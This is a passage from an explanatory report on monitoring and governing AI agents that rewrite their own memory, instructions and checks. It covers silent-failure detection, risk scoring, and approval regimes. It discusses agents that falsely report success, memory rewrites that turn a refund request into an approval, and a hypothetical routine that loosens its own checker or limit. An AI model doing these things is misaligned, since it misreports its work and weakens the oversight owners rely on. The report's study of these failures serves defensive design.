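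Operators can roughly estimate how many errors they miss by planting some themselves. Suppose an operator alters 20 unimportant entries in a test agent's memory, and its usual monitoring catches five. If the same monitoring found ten real errors over that period, the true number may be closer to 40. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder to find because people plant only the errors they can think of.

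### Matching the method to the failure

No single check covers all four mechanisms. The ratings below are inferences from the cases.

| Method | Alert never arrives | False report of success | Vague decline | Automation compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a missing success signal | Strong | Useless unless success means a verified result | Useless | Useless |
| Outcome check outside the agent | Strong if its own alarm works | Strong | Weak | Weak, since the outcome still looks right |
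| Questions with known answers | Weak | Strong for claims about memory | Fairly strong for memory damage | Weak |
| Change summary to a named person | Fair, if the person misses the summary when it stops | Strong if ordinary code compares the files | Helps to date the start | Fairly strong if it counts repairs |

### Alarms on a missing success signal

GitLab's scheduler sent a message only when a backup failed, so silence implied success. Instead, the routine can send a short message each time it succeeds, and a separate service can raise an alarm if none arrives by a deadline. The alarm then goes off even if email is rejected, the scheduler crashes or someone switches off the machine. GitLab would have learned within a day or so that its backups were failing.

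The service that waits for the message has to run somewhere else and have its own way of reaching a person. Somebody should also test it occasionally by skipping a run on purpose. An OpenClaw owner could use this for the 3 a.m. memory job, with the message due by perhaps 5 a.m.

A success message can be misleading if success is poorly defined. Ash, for example, would have sent one after its email reset. A backup job should report success only after a test restore, and a memory job only after reading back the new file and counting its entries.

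### Outcome checks outside the agent

The owner who opened the mailbox on the provider's website made an outcome check. It worked because the owner looked at the mailbox directly, without relying on the agent. A list of running processes would have revealed the two endless scripts in the same way. A short program can check the outcomes of many of an agent's state changes, such as whether a deleted file is gone, a scheduled job exists, or a rule still appears in the instruction file.

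Researchers have had some success in automatically generating checks for silent failures. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, turned developers' existing tests into checks that run continuously in live systems. The checks caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced. For failures that leave part of a program stuck, the 2020 study by Lou and colleagues generated small imitations of the program's own operations and ran them alongside it. These imitations detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds, while the best hand-written detector found 11. Both methods rely on code and tests that specify what the program should do. An agent's memory has no such specification, so its owner has to write the checks or settle for simple ones.

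An outcome check also needs repeating, because many of the failures in ordinary software began only after it had worked as promised for a while. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that when an agent updates its own state, a test that it no longer does something harmful can't show whether the stored cause is gone or merely inactive. The survey found little evidence on whether repairs last once the agent starts learning again. After removing a bad memory entry, an owner should therefore look for copies of it in skills, summaries and daily notes, and repeat the check after the next few nightly runs.

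### Questions with known answers

An owner can ask an agent the same questions before and after a maintenance run and compare the answers. Zou's evening-and-morning test did this in an experiment. Doing it routinely on a deployed agent is still only a proposal, but it needs little more than a list of questions and a script.

The less damage there is, the more questions the test needs to detect it. Suppose a run damages a share *p* of the entries in memory, and each of *n* questions tests one entry chosen at random. The chance that every question misses the damage is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the entries are damaged, 20 questions miss it 36% of the time and 60 questions miss it 5% of the time. It makes more sense to ask about the most important rules every time and pick the rest at random.

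Questions about rules should describe a situation, because an agent may be able to recite its rule about outside recipients and still agree to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Since a model's answers vary between attempts, the script should repeat a failed question a few times before it alerts anyone.

The test can also change the memory it measures. OpenClaw's routine favours memories that the agent looks up often, so if the agent answered test questions in ordinary sessions every night, the tested facts would be more likely to survive than the untested ones, and the results would look better than they should. Questioning a copy of the agent avoids this, as long as the copy's transcripts and lookup records are kept away from the routine.

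Even with good questions, a test that started with a fresh session would have missed the Claude Code bug. To catch it, testers would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, send at least two more messages, and then ask why the agent had made an earlier edit.

### Change summaries sent to a named person

Knight Capital's warnings went to a group of staff, and nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing backups. Sending a summary of changes to one named person avoids both problems, as long as someone else takes over when that person is away.

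Ordinary code should produce the summary by comparing the files before and after the run. If the agent writes it, the summary may repeat the agent's mistake, as Ash's would have. The summary should start with deleted entries, changes to standing instructions and anything involving credentials, along with the number of retries and rejected rewrites, which would otherwise probably go unnoticed.

Most owners would soon stop reading a nightly summary, so it is better to send one immediately only when a run deletes something or changes a standing instruction, and to list everything else weekly. Even if nobody reads the summaries when they arrive, an owner who later notices odd behaviour can use the dated entries to see which changes came just before it.

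### Monitoring across sessions

Some faults show up only as a pattern over many sessions. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that looks for such patterns in another agent's logs. It reads up to 500 recent events, typically from the last 24 hours. Using fixed rules and no language model, it scores each event from 0 to 1 and labels it with a human emotion. A long delay, for example, might be labeled "frustration" and scored 0.9. The program stores the scores between runs, sorts them into strengths, opportunities and failures, and uses the result to rewrite one marked section of the agent's prompt. It also proposes changes to the agent's code but doesn't apply them.

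Cruz tested VIGIL on a purpose-built agent that set reminders. The agent reported success for every reminder before the server had confirmed it, and the confirmation came 97 seconds later on average. All the reminders eventually went through, so nothing crashed. VIGIL flagged the pattern and proposed that the agent wait for confirmation. This was a fairly easy case because there were only 12 events and the confirmations were in the same logs. Ash's logs, by contrast, would not have shown what was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

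During the same test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed because two parts of its code had conflicting requirements for an input. The program reported the exact error, gave a provisional diagnosis based on its stored scores and suggested a repair, which a person then made. Other monitors have failed too, as when Facebook's faulty audit tool let through a command that it should have blocked. Such failures need to be as visible as VIGIL's, because people become less careful when they believe a monitor is working.

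VIGIL may be less suited to detecting slow decline. By default, an event's score halves every 12 hours, so an event from two days ago counts for a sixteenth of its original value. The program also discards most events that score below 0.25. Both rules reduce noise, but they may also hide a slow decline, which consists largely of small faults spread over weeks.

A 2026 version of the work included a test with 20 agents over seven episodes. Cruz reports that VIGIL was the only one of four systems to detect new kinds of failure, doing so in the fourth episode, and that none raised a false alarm. Another system missed drift for five episodes. All three repetitions gave identical results, as expected from fixed rules, so the second and third add little evidence. Seven episodes is also a short test, since the models that managed their own memory in Zhang and colleagues' experiments declined only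 after dozens of updates.

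## What makes one state change riskier than another

No owner can examine every change that a maintenance routine makes, so it helps to know which changes could do the most harm. Five properties account for most of the difference:

- Reversibility is how completely someone can restore the earlier state, and how much effort that takes.
- Blast radius is how much one faulty change can harm before someone stops it.
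- Visibility is how likely the change is to reach a person who can act on it. A plain-text file that nobody opens has low visibility.
- Influence on later behaviour is how many of the agent's later decisions the change affects, and how strongly.
- Frequency is how often the routine makes that kind of change.

Blast radius and influence are easy to confuse. Deleting a folder of family photos has a large blast radius but hardly changes how the agent behaves. An instruction to use British spelling affects nearly every reply but can't do much damage.

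Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever made the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sort agents' actions into five classes:

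| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person or an outside process; includes credentials and access | Ask each time |
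| R4, irreversible | Disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act autonomously |

Even with definitions this careful, ratings vary. Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, and only 75 ratings matched those in the project's draft register. Nearly all the others were higher than the register's, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. Whether a change can be undone also depends on circumstances. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

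### A formula for combining the properties

It would be convenient to combine the properties into one number. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes a score called governance load for each part of an agent that can change:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how reversible its changes are, and o is how easily people can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, prevents division by zero when people can't observe a part at all. The score rises as changes become more frequent, more influential, harder to undo and harder to see.

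Tallam gives illustrative values for memory and for the self-description file, which sets out the agent's role and character and which the agent loads like any other instruction file:

| | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Self-description file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61, and the self-description file scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.02, so memory's score is about 25 times as high. Tallam presents the values as heuristic and the formula as a conceptual tool, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but the ranking matters if anyone uses the score to decide what to review.

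Tallam doesn't specify how to convert a frequency into a value of μ, but if 1 means daily, then a routine that permanently deletes old customer records once a year has a μ of 1/365, or about 0.003. If the records are as influential and as visible as memory, and nobody can recover them (r = 0), the routine scores about 0.004, less than a fifth of the self-description file's score. Even with the strongest possible influence and no visibility, it couldn't score above 0.055.

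The formula is meant to measure how much oversight a part of the agent needs over time, and a yearly purge needs little for most of the year. But knowing that the next purge is a year away doesn't help an owner decide whether to review tonight's. Without μ, the purge scores 1.33 and memory 0.87, which seems the right order.

Even with frequency left out, the self-description file still scores only 0.02, because its text is easy to read and easy to change back. Yet the agent loads the file in every session, and Tallam argues elsewhere in the paper that such a file works like a constitution. Raising c to 1 only doubles the score. The value of r is a bigger problem. In Tallam's experiment, about two-thirds of a change in behaviour remained after the file was restored to its original wording. If r measured how reversible the behaviour is, rather than the text, it would be about 0.32, and with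 c at 1 the file would score 0.65, slightly above memory instead of far below it.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Engineers and hospitals were ranking risks long before AI agents existed. One method they use is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can fail and ranks them. Traditionally, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores.

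Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing faults that both score 240 when ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection are multiplied. One can kill a customer, but inspectors catch nearly all the faulty parts (10 × 8 × 3). The other is a minor annoyance that inspectors rarely catch (3 × 8 × 10).

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why multiplying the scores is mathematically flawed. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of ranks has no clear meaning. The same one-point change can also shift the product by very different amounts. With severity listed first, failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both total 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

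Multiplication is the right way to calculate a routine's expected yearly loss, which is the number of runs times the chance of a fault in each run times the average loss per fault. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of a fault, a bad nightly merge costs $5 and a bad yearly purge costs $50,000. The merges then cost about $18 a year on average and the purge $500. The purge ranks higher even though it runs less often, because the calculation includes the size of each loss in dollars. Tallam's formula has no term for blast radius, and a scale that stops at 1 leaves little room for one. Owners of agents rarely know the real probabilities and costs, so in practice they can't reliably calculate expected loss either.

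AIAG (2019), a US car industry body, and its German counterpart replaced the product of the scores with tables that give an action priority for each combination of scores, weighting severity most. A simpler fix is to keep the product but override it for the worst cases. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of drug handling in clinical trials, selected every failure with the top severity score, whatever its product. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on proton therapy, still multiplies scores, but only to compare ways of checking the same treatment process. It warns that the product can distort priorities when severity is high and occurrence is low, which is true of the yearly purge.

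For agents, a good score on one property shouldn't cancel a very bad score on another. Waghmare and Sufi follow this rule by classifying each action by its worst effect. This leads to more interruptions, with 172 of 536 tools (32%) falling in the three classes where the software prompts a person by default. Frequency is still useful for planning how much a person will have to read. Frequent changes also build on each other, as the experiments with repeated memory rewriting showed.

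### The argument that reversible changes need no review

Many people would let an agent make any change that they can undo. "Act, then notify" expresses this view, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that the less repairable an action is, the more review it needs beforehand. If undoing works, a mistake is a temporary nuisance, and reviewing every change in advance would use up attention that riskier changes need. The argument has three premises:

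1. Someone can restore the old state.
2. Someone will notice the fault while restoration is still possible.
3. Nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

Suppose a shop's support agent notes that a customer has asked for a $400 refund and that a supervisor will decide. That night, the agent's memory routine rewrites the note as "Refund of $400 approved".

This is a realistic mistake. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured the share of memories that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done. With Google's Gemma model, the share rose from 15.8% when the model first wrote the memories to 78.1% by the fourth round of rewriting. With Alibaba's Qwen, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. Both models were also fairly small.

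A state change is riskier when the shop can't easily restore the old state. Within one session, a program can cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, which is why *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the agent's context and beliefs as "always rollbackable". A stored memory is harder to roll back because the agent may copy it. By Friday, the false approval could also be in a daily note, a summary of the customer's history and a list of recent refunds.

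*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces such copies through records of what the agent read and wrote. The researchers tested it on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the faulty memories for it. It corrected the immediate answer in 85.3% of cases, but the failure recurred 26.6% of the time when the agent used the repaired memory again. Restoring everything to its Monday state would remove all the copies, along with four days of correct memories. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file erased later work in all eight cases where someone had edited the file since. The shop can therefore get the old state back, but the longer it waits, the more later work it loses.

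**Will anyone notice in time?** The customer has no reason to complain about receiving money, and the agent is unlikely to notice the mistake. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes experiments that altered entries in an agent's working memory partway through tasks. The agent often caught the change while the earlier conversation was still in its context. It never recovered when the altered entry was a fact it had written down before a context reset, because nothing remained to contradict the entry. The support agent is in the same position on Tuesday morning if it starts a new session with only its memory.

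An agent may also follow a misleading memory after identifying the correct answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) includes an arithmetic problem in which a misleading memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent identified 61 as the correct answer but still gave 122.

The shop's accountant would probably find the refund at the end of the month. If the shop keeps seven nightly copies of the memory and errors are spread evenly over a 30-day month, only about 23% of the errors would still have a usable copy by then. Keeping copies for longer or checking refunds weekly would fix this.

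**Does anything irreversible happen meanwhile?** The memory edit looks reversible by itself, but it leads to an action that isn't. When the customer asks about the refund on Tuesday, the agent confirms that the shop has approved it and sends the $400. Restoring the memory doesn't retract the message or return the money. Wang and colleagues state that their method can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo by the consequences it reverses, not just the command.

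The shop may also struggle to find all the effects of the error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the vast majority of the systems it covers cannot list the decisions that a bad record affected. The agent might also treat the false approval as a precedent. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agent memory, includes the risk that an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and also offers them to customers who signed for their parcels.

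The argument fails for this memory, mainly because the fault is hard to notice and the agent can act on it within hours. The argument works much better for archiving an unused skill, because the folder stays intact and there is no deadline for restoring it. Until the skill is restored, the agent does the task less well or asks for help.

Owners can also make the premises true by limiting what an agent's memory can authorize. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from that information's authority to influence a later action. If the payment tool accepts approvals only from the shop's refund database, the agent can store a false approval but can't use it to spend money. The customer may still get an awkward message, but the rejected payment gives someone a reason to check the agent's memory the next day.

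### Six harder examples

The ratings in this table are judgements, and most depend on how the owner has set up the agent.

| Change | Reversibility | Blast radius | Visibility | Influence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two memories | High if the old text survives | Tasks that use the memory | Low | Depends on the content | Nightly |
| Deleting logs | None | Small by itself | Low | None directly | Weekly or monthly |
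| Renewing a credential | The old one may stop working, but a replacement is usually easy | Everything that uses the login | High if it fails | Little | Every few months |
| Updating a dependency | High, unless the update converts data | Every tool that uses it | High for crashes, low for wrong results | Moderate | Weekly |
| Disabling a failing job | High, except for missed runs | Depends on the job | Very low | Depends on the job | Rare |
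| Rewriting the instruction file | High for the text, lower for behaviour | Every task | High if someone compares versions | Strongest | Rare |

Merging two memories can produce a false statement from true ones. In one of Liu and Zhao's examples, the conversations showed that a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and that her friends were supportive in general. The merged memory described her as actively building the academy with their support. Merging two notes about the same address is fairly safe, but merging notes about requests, decisions, promises or money is riskier because a small change in wording can turn a request into permission.

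Deleting logs can make other changes harder to reverse, because the logs may be the only evidence for tracing a bad memory or rebuilding a good one. This risk is best assessed before the deletion, since the agent rarely reads its logs and people are unlikely to notice they are missing until they need them.

Waghmare and Sufi's R3 covers both changes that need a person's help to undo and all changes to access, a mix they acknowledge. The agent should ask each time it makes an R3 change, which includes renewing a credential such as a password or access key. That seems too strict for a scheduled renewal with the same permissions, particularly as a missed renewal can lock the agent out. The agent should still ask before getting a new credential with broader permissions, because these increase the damage that every later mistake can do.

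A dependency is third-party software that the agent's tools rely on. Reinstalling the previous version usually undoes a faulty update, but a malicious update could copy the agent's passwords within seconds of installation. The damage can also extend beyond one agent if thousands install the same update on the same night.

Disabling a scheduled job that keeps failing can do lasting harm, even though anyone can switch the job back on. It stops the error messages that might have led someone to notice the failure, and if the job was a backup, no later action can create the copies it should have made. People easily overlook this kind of omission. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that listed ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. Neither team included missed doses, the failure most often reported in the hospitals' records. Before disabling a job, a routine should at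 least find out what depends on it, and it should then tell the owner that the job has stopped.

Rewriting the instruction file has the widest influence of the six. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a hundred spelling mistakes in the file probably doesn't affect the agent's behavior, but changing "ask before sending any payment" to "ask before sending any large payment" lets the agent decide what counts as large.

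### Changes to the checking machinery

Some changes do no harm themselves but make later harm harder to catch. A routine makes this kind of change when it alters its own schedule, permissions, logs or checker. Such a change can look trivial when judged by the five properties. It may be one number in a settings file that is easy to read and restore and has no effect on the agent's answers.

Suppose a routine raised OpenClaw's limit on memory loss from 25% to 50% per run. A week of nightly rewrites could then leave less than 1% of the original entries, whereas the old limit would have preserved at least about 13%. Nothing would go wrong on the night of the change, and every later rewrite would pass its check, so the limit doesn't really constrain a routine that can raise it.

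Changes to an agent's schedule, permissions and logs can also make its later changes riskier. If a job that rewrites memory every week starts running every night, an owner who checks the memory weekly sees only the combined result of seven rewrites. Tallam recommends that review keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing. If a routine that could edit only memory gains access to the instruction file, one bad run can affect every task. If the routine also stops saving the text it replaces, the owner may be unable to undo its next mistake.

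The effect can also accumulate. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's safeguards help determine which later changes it keeps. If a checker wrongly rejects good rewrites, a routine might loosen it. The looser checker would then let through another change that loosens it further, even though each adjustment could have a sensible reason.

It makes sense to rate a change to the checking machinery by the worst later change it could let through. Raising the memory limit is then as serious as losing half the memory in one night, and letting a routine edit its own permissions is as serious as the worst action those permissions could allow. Tallam recommends separating "authorization to act from authorization to become", meaning that permission to do a job shouldn't include permission to change the agent that does it. A routine could still report that its limit seems too strict and propose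 a new one, as long as it can't apply the new limit itself.

Making a check stricter is usually safer than loosening it, but it still carries risk. A memory check that rejects everything would leave the agent with outdated facts, and a stricter rule on network access could block the messages that confirm a backup has run.

Owners need to identify the checking machinery by what it does, because they can't always recognize it from file names. A log-deletion job is part of it if people use those logs to investigate errors. So are the password for the account that sends alerts and a failing scheduled job that tests the backups. At GitLab, it included the mail settings that caused the receiving server to reject the failure notices, though probably nobody thought of them that way.

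## Review by people before a change

If a maintenance routine can turn a refund request into an approved refund overnight, restoring the old file later may not be enough. It makes sense for a person to check that kind of change before it takes effect, but no one can check every change. Organisations that run computer systems, nuclear plants and medical devices have the same problem, and agents' owners can borrow from their rules.

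### Five rules for deciding what needs approval

ITIL is a widely used framework for managing IT services. Its official definition of a change, which AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes, covers adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services". Rewriting an agent's memory would count. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university IT department's guide, describes three types:

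- Standard changes are routine, carry little risk and follow a documented procedure. The organisation approves the procedure in advance and doesn't assess each use of it.
- Normal changes need scheduling, an assessment in proportion to their risk, and approval from a designated authority. A colleague's review or an automated test can be enough. For high-impact changes, a change advisory board, which is a committee that discusses proposed changes, may give advice.
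- Emergency changes have to happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident.

Staff who want to make a change usually decide which type it is. A standard change gets a full risk assessment when someone first defines it. According to BMC, which sells IT management software, it needs another only if someone modifies it because of a business change or an incident. These types come from the fourth version of ITIL. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* reports that version 5 keeps the names of all 34 management practices, though many of the detailed guides were due for revision in late 2026.

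Control CM-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires each organisation to decide and document which types of change it will control. The organisation's reviewers then approve or reject every proposed change of those types, taking security and privacy into account, and keep a record. CM-3 sets no risk threshold. If an organisation leaves agent memory off its list, nobody has to review memory rewrites under this control.

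US nuclear plants have a much more specific test. Each plant has a safety analysis report describing the plant and the accidents it has to withstand. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can change what the report describes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four concern more-than-minimal increases in the frequency of known accidents, the likelihood of known malfunctions in safety equipment, or the consequences of either. Two concern a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new result. The other two concern changes to the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

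The operator applies this test itself, keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. The criterion about methods is particularly relevant to agents. It stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. Similarly, a memory routine shouldn't be able to raise its own loss limit.

Makers of medical devices often have to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change. For software that uses AI, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker then judges whether each update fits it. An update outside the plan may need a new submission.

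The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. The provider judges whether a change is substantial and in many cases also carries out the assessment, though an outside body must assess some systems. Most personal agents probably aren't high-risk under the Act, so their owners can treat the provision as a model rather than an obligation.

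| Rule | Limits on how people make the change | Limits on its effects | Who judges each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIL standard change | A documented procedure | Low risk, assessed once | Staff making the change |
| NIST CM-3 | Set by the organisation | Set by the organisation | The organisation's reviewers |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | No departure from the approved methods of analysis | The other seven criteria | The plant's operator |
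| FDA change plan | A protocol for development, testing and release | Performance requirements in the plan | The maker |
| EU AI Act | The provider's technical documentation | Compliance and intended purpose | The provider |

### Approving a type of change once

All of these rules let people decide once about a bounded type of change rather than separately about every instance. A nightly routine could then need one approval a year instead of 365.

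This works best when each instance closely resembles the one the reviewer had in mind. A scheduled password renewal is much the same every time. A memory routine follows the same procedure every night but produces different text, so even a good procedure can rewrite "requested" as "approved". Approval of a memory routine therefore has to limit its effects as well as its procedure, as the nuclear rule and the FDA's plans do.

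In most of these systems, whoever makes the change also judges whether it fits the approved type. A company has an interest in concluding that it does, so regulators require records and carry out inspections. An agent may have no such interest, but a model that misread a note when rewriting it could easily misread it again when checking the rewrite. A person or ordinary code should therefore judge whether an agent's change fits the approved type.

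Approving a type of change once gives little protection if the type has no real limits. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules permit any command that starts Python or Node, two programs that run code. Since that code can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule allows nearly everything.

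### A sample approval for a memory routine

For the shop's support agent, an approval for nightly memory consolidation could look like this:

1. Once a night, the routine may merge duplicate entries, turn phrases like "last week" into dates, and remove entries that a later record contradicts. It may change only the file of customer notes.
2. The support manager must approve any change to an entry about a refund, payment, promise, permission or standing instruction.
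3. The routine uses the model and prompt attached to this approval. It writes to a copy and names the source of every entry it changes.
4. A program that the agent can't edit compares the copy with the live file. It rejects the copy if more than 5% of the live entries are missing, or more than 15% of those in the last version that the manager read. A merged entry counts as present if its replacement names it as a source.
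5. The shop keeps every replaced file for 90 days, in storage that the agent can't write to.
6. The manager reads the full comparison for one run a week, chosen at random.
7. This approval ends after 90 days. It ends sooner if anyone changes the model, prompt, schedule or limits, or traces an error to the agent's memory.

The 15% limit guards against slow losses, since removing 5% every night would leave only about 21% of the entries after 30 nights.

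The approval should end when the model changes because, in a harness like Hermes, a user who switches to a cheaper chat model can also change the housekeeping model to one that nobody has approved for that work.

Item 2 is the hardest to enforce. A program can search for "refund" or a dollar sign, but it would miss "sort this out for her as we agreed". Keeping such notes in a separate file that the routine can't write to would be safer, but the agent would have to recognise them when it first writes them down, and it will sometimes put one in the wrong file. The manager may find some of those mistakes during the weekly reading.

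### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on prior approval comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who work in software. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analyses DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017. The main result, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, is that teams that needed a manager or board outside the team to approve changes delivered more slowly, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. External approval did not correlate with the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure in live use.

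DORA's 2019 survey also found no evidence that more formal external review went with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches that are more likely to go wrong. It recommends review by a colleague during development, automated tests and monitoring, and an ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency.

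These surveys can't establish that approval boards are useless. People rated their own teams, and DORA recruited them largely through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they weren't a random sample. People frustrated with a slow board may also rate their team's performance lower.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Octopus Deploy notes that some organisations set up boards after a series of failed releases. If those boards then brought the organisations' failure rates down to the average, a survey would show no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards had helped.

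Counting failures per release can also hide a drop in the number of failures. Suppose a board makes a team combine four weekly releases into one monthly release, and 10% of releases fail either way. The team's failure rate hasn't changed, but it has a quarter as many failed releases for the same amount of work. The team isn't necessarily better off, because each failure may be bigger and harder to trace. But an unchanged failure rate doesn't mean that the board caught nothing.

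DORA's 2023 report found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. Its 2025 report associated AI use with faster delivery but also with less stable software. Neither result shows whether a reviewer who takes longer catches more faults.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined data from financial firms. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021), advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes that the FCA reviewed from 2019, and some firms' boards had never rejected one. Major changes were still twice as likely as standard changes to cause an incident. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the FCA's suggestion that boards work more like "flight control" than like a check on quality. A board can be useful in that role because it can stop two teams from changing connected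 systems on the same night.

The firms did need some effective check. Changes caused 7.4% of their customer-facing incidents but 24% of the most severe ones.

Most of this evidence is about approval by people far from the work. An owner who reads a rewrite of an agent's notes is more like the colleague DORA recommends, because the owner often knows the facts. But owners are busy and see a lot of requests.

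### What a 97% acceptance rate means

When Claude Code isn't allowed to run a command on its own, it can ask the user for permission. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. A careful user who rejects only those five has an acceptance rate of 99.5%, which is higher than the actual rate. A user with a 97% rate rejects 30 prompts, which might include all five dangerous commands or none of them. Users also reject safe commands they don't want.

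Likewise, the financial firms' boards may be doing their job well even if they approve nearly everything, because staff may drop weak proposals when they expect hard questions. Testing whether reviewers catch faults requires someone who knows where the faults are.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

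This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%. The result may be worse than in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why Claude Code would stop asking most users for approval by default. The fall during long sessions fits with fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest.

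Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of these rejections are probably matters of taste, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but people do seem to exercise more judgement over one readable proposal than over dozens of isolated commands. A memory routine should therefore send its owner a single list of the changes that need a decision, with the most serious first, rather than ask about each edit, which would train the owner to click "approve" out of habit.

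Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off, so a strict review rule can result in no review. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Claude's 388 proposed repairs

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a maintenance experiment in which people gave the final approval. For several weeks, Claude ran daily maintenance on Anthropic's own apps and proposed 388 code changes. When Cherny posted about it on X in August 2026, staff had merged 180 of them into the main version of the code. AI Builders Digest (2026) quotes him as saying there were "early signs of life that this might be possible".

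新智元's *388个PR全部AI操刀，180个已合并！Claude之父：程序员只剩下签字* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work. Separate routines covered the iOS, Android, desktop and web apps, the command-line program, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. They reported their progress in a Slack channel. None of the eleven kinds of task involved building anything new. One routine opened an app in a simulator and tapped around until it crashed, then looked for the cause and proposed a fix. Others merged near-duplicate code, removed tests that could never fail, and investigated tests that failed only sometimes.

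If analysis could prove that a piece of code would never run, Claude proposed deleting it immediately. If the code only looked unused, Claude first added logging to record any use, waited a day, and proposed deletion if nothing had run it. Logging is a better test of use than age alone, but one day is too short for code that runs only at the end of the month.

The routines changed the apps' code and not the agent's stored state, so this wasn't quite self-maintenance in the sense used here, but the review process is still a useful model. Each crash fix had to come with steps for reproducing the crash, so reviewers could check the evidence without having to gather it themselves. Similarly, a memory routine could attach to each new entry the transcript sentence that supports it.

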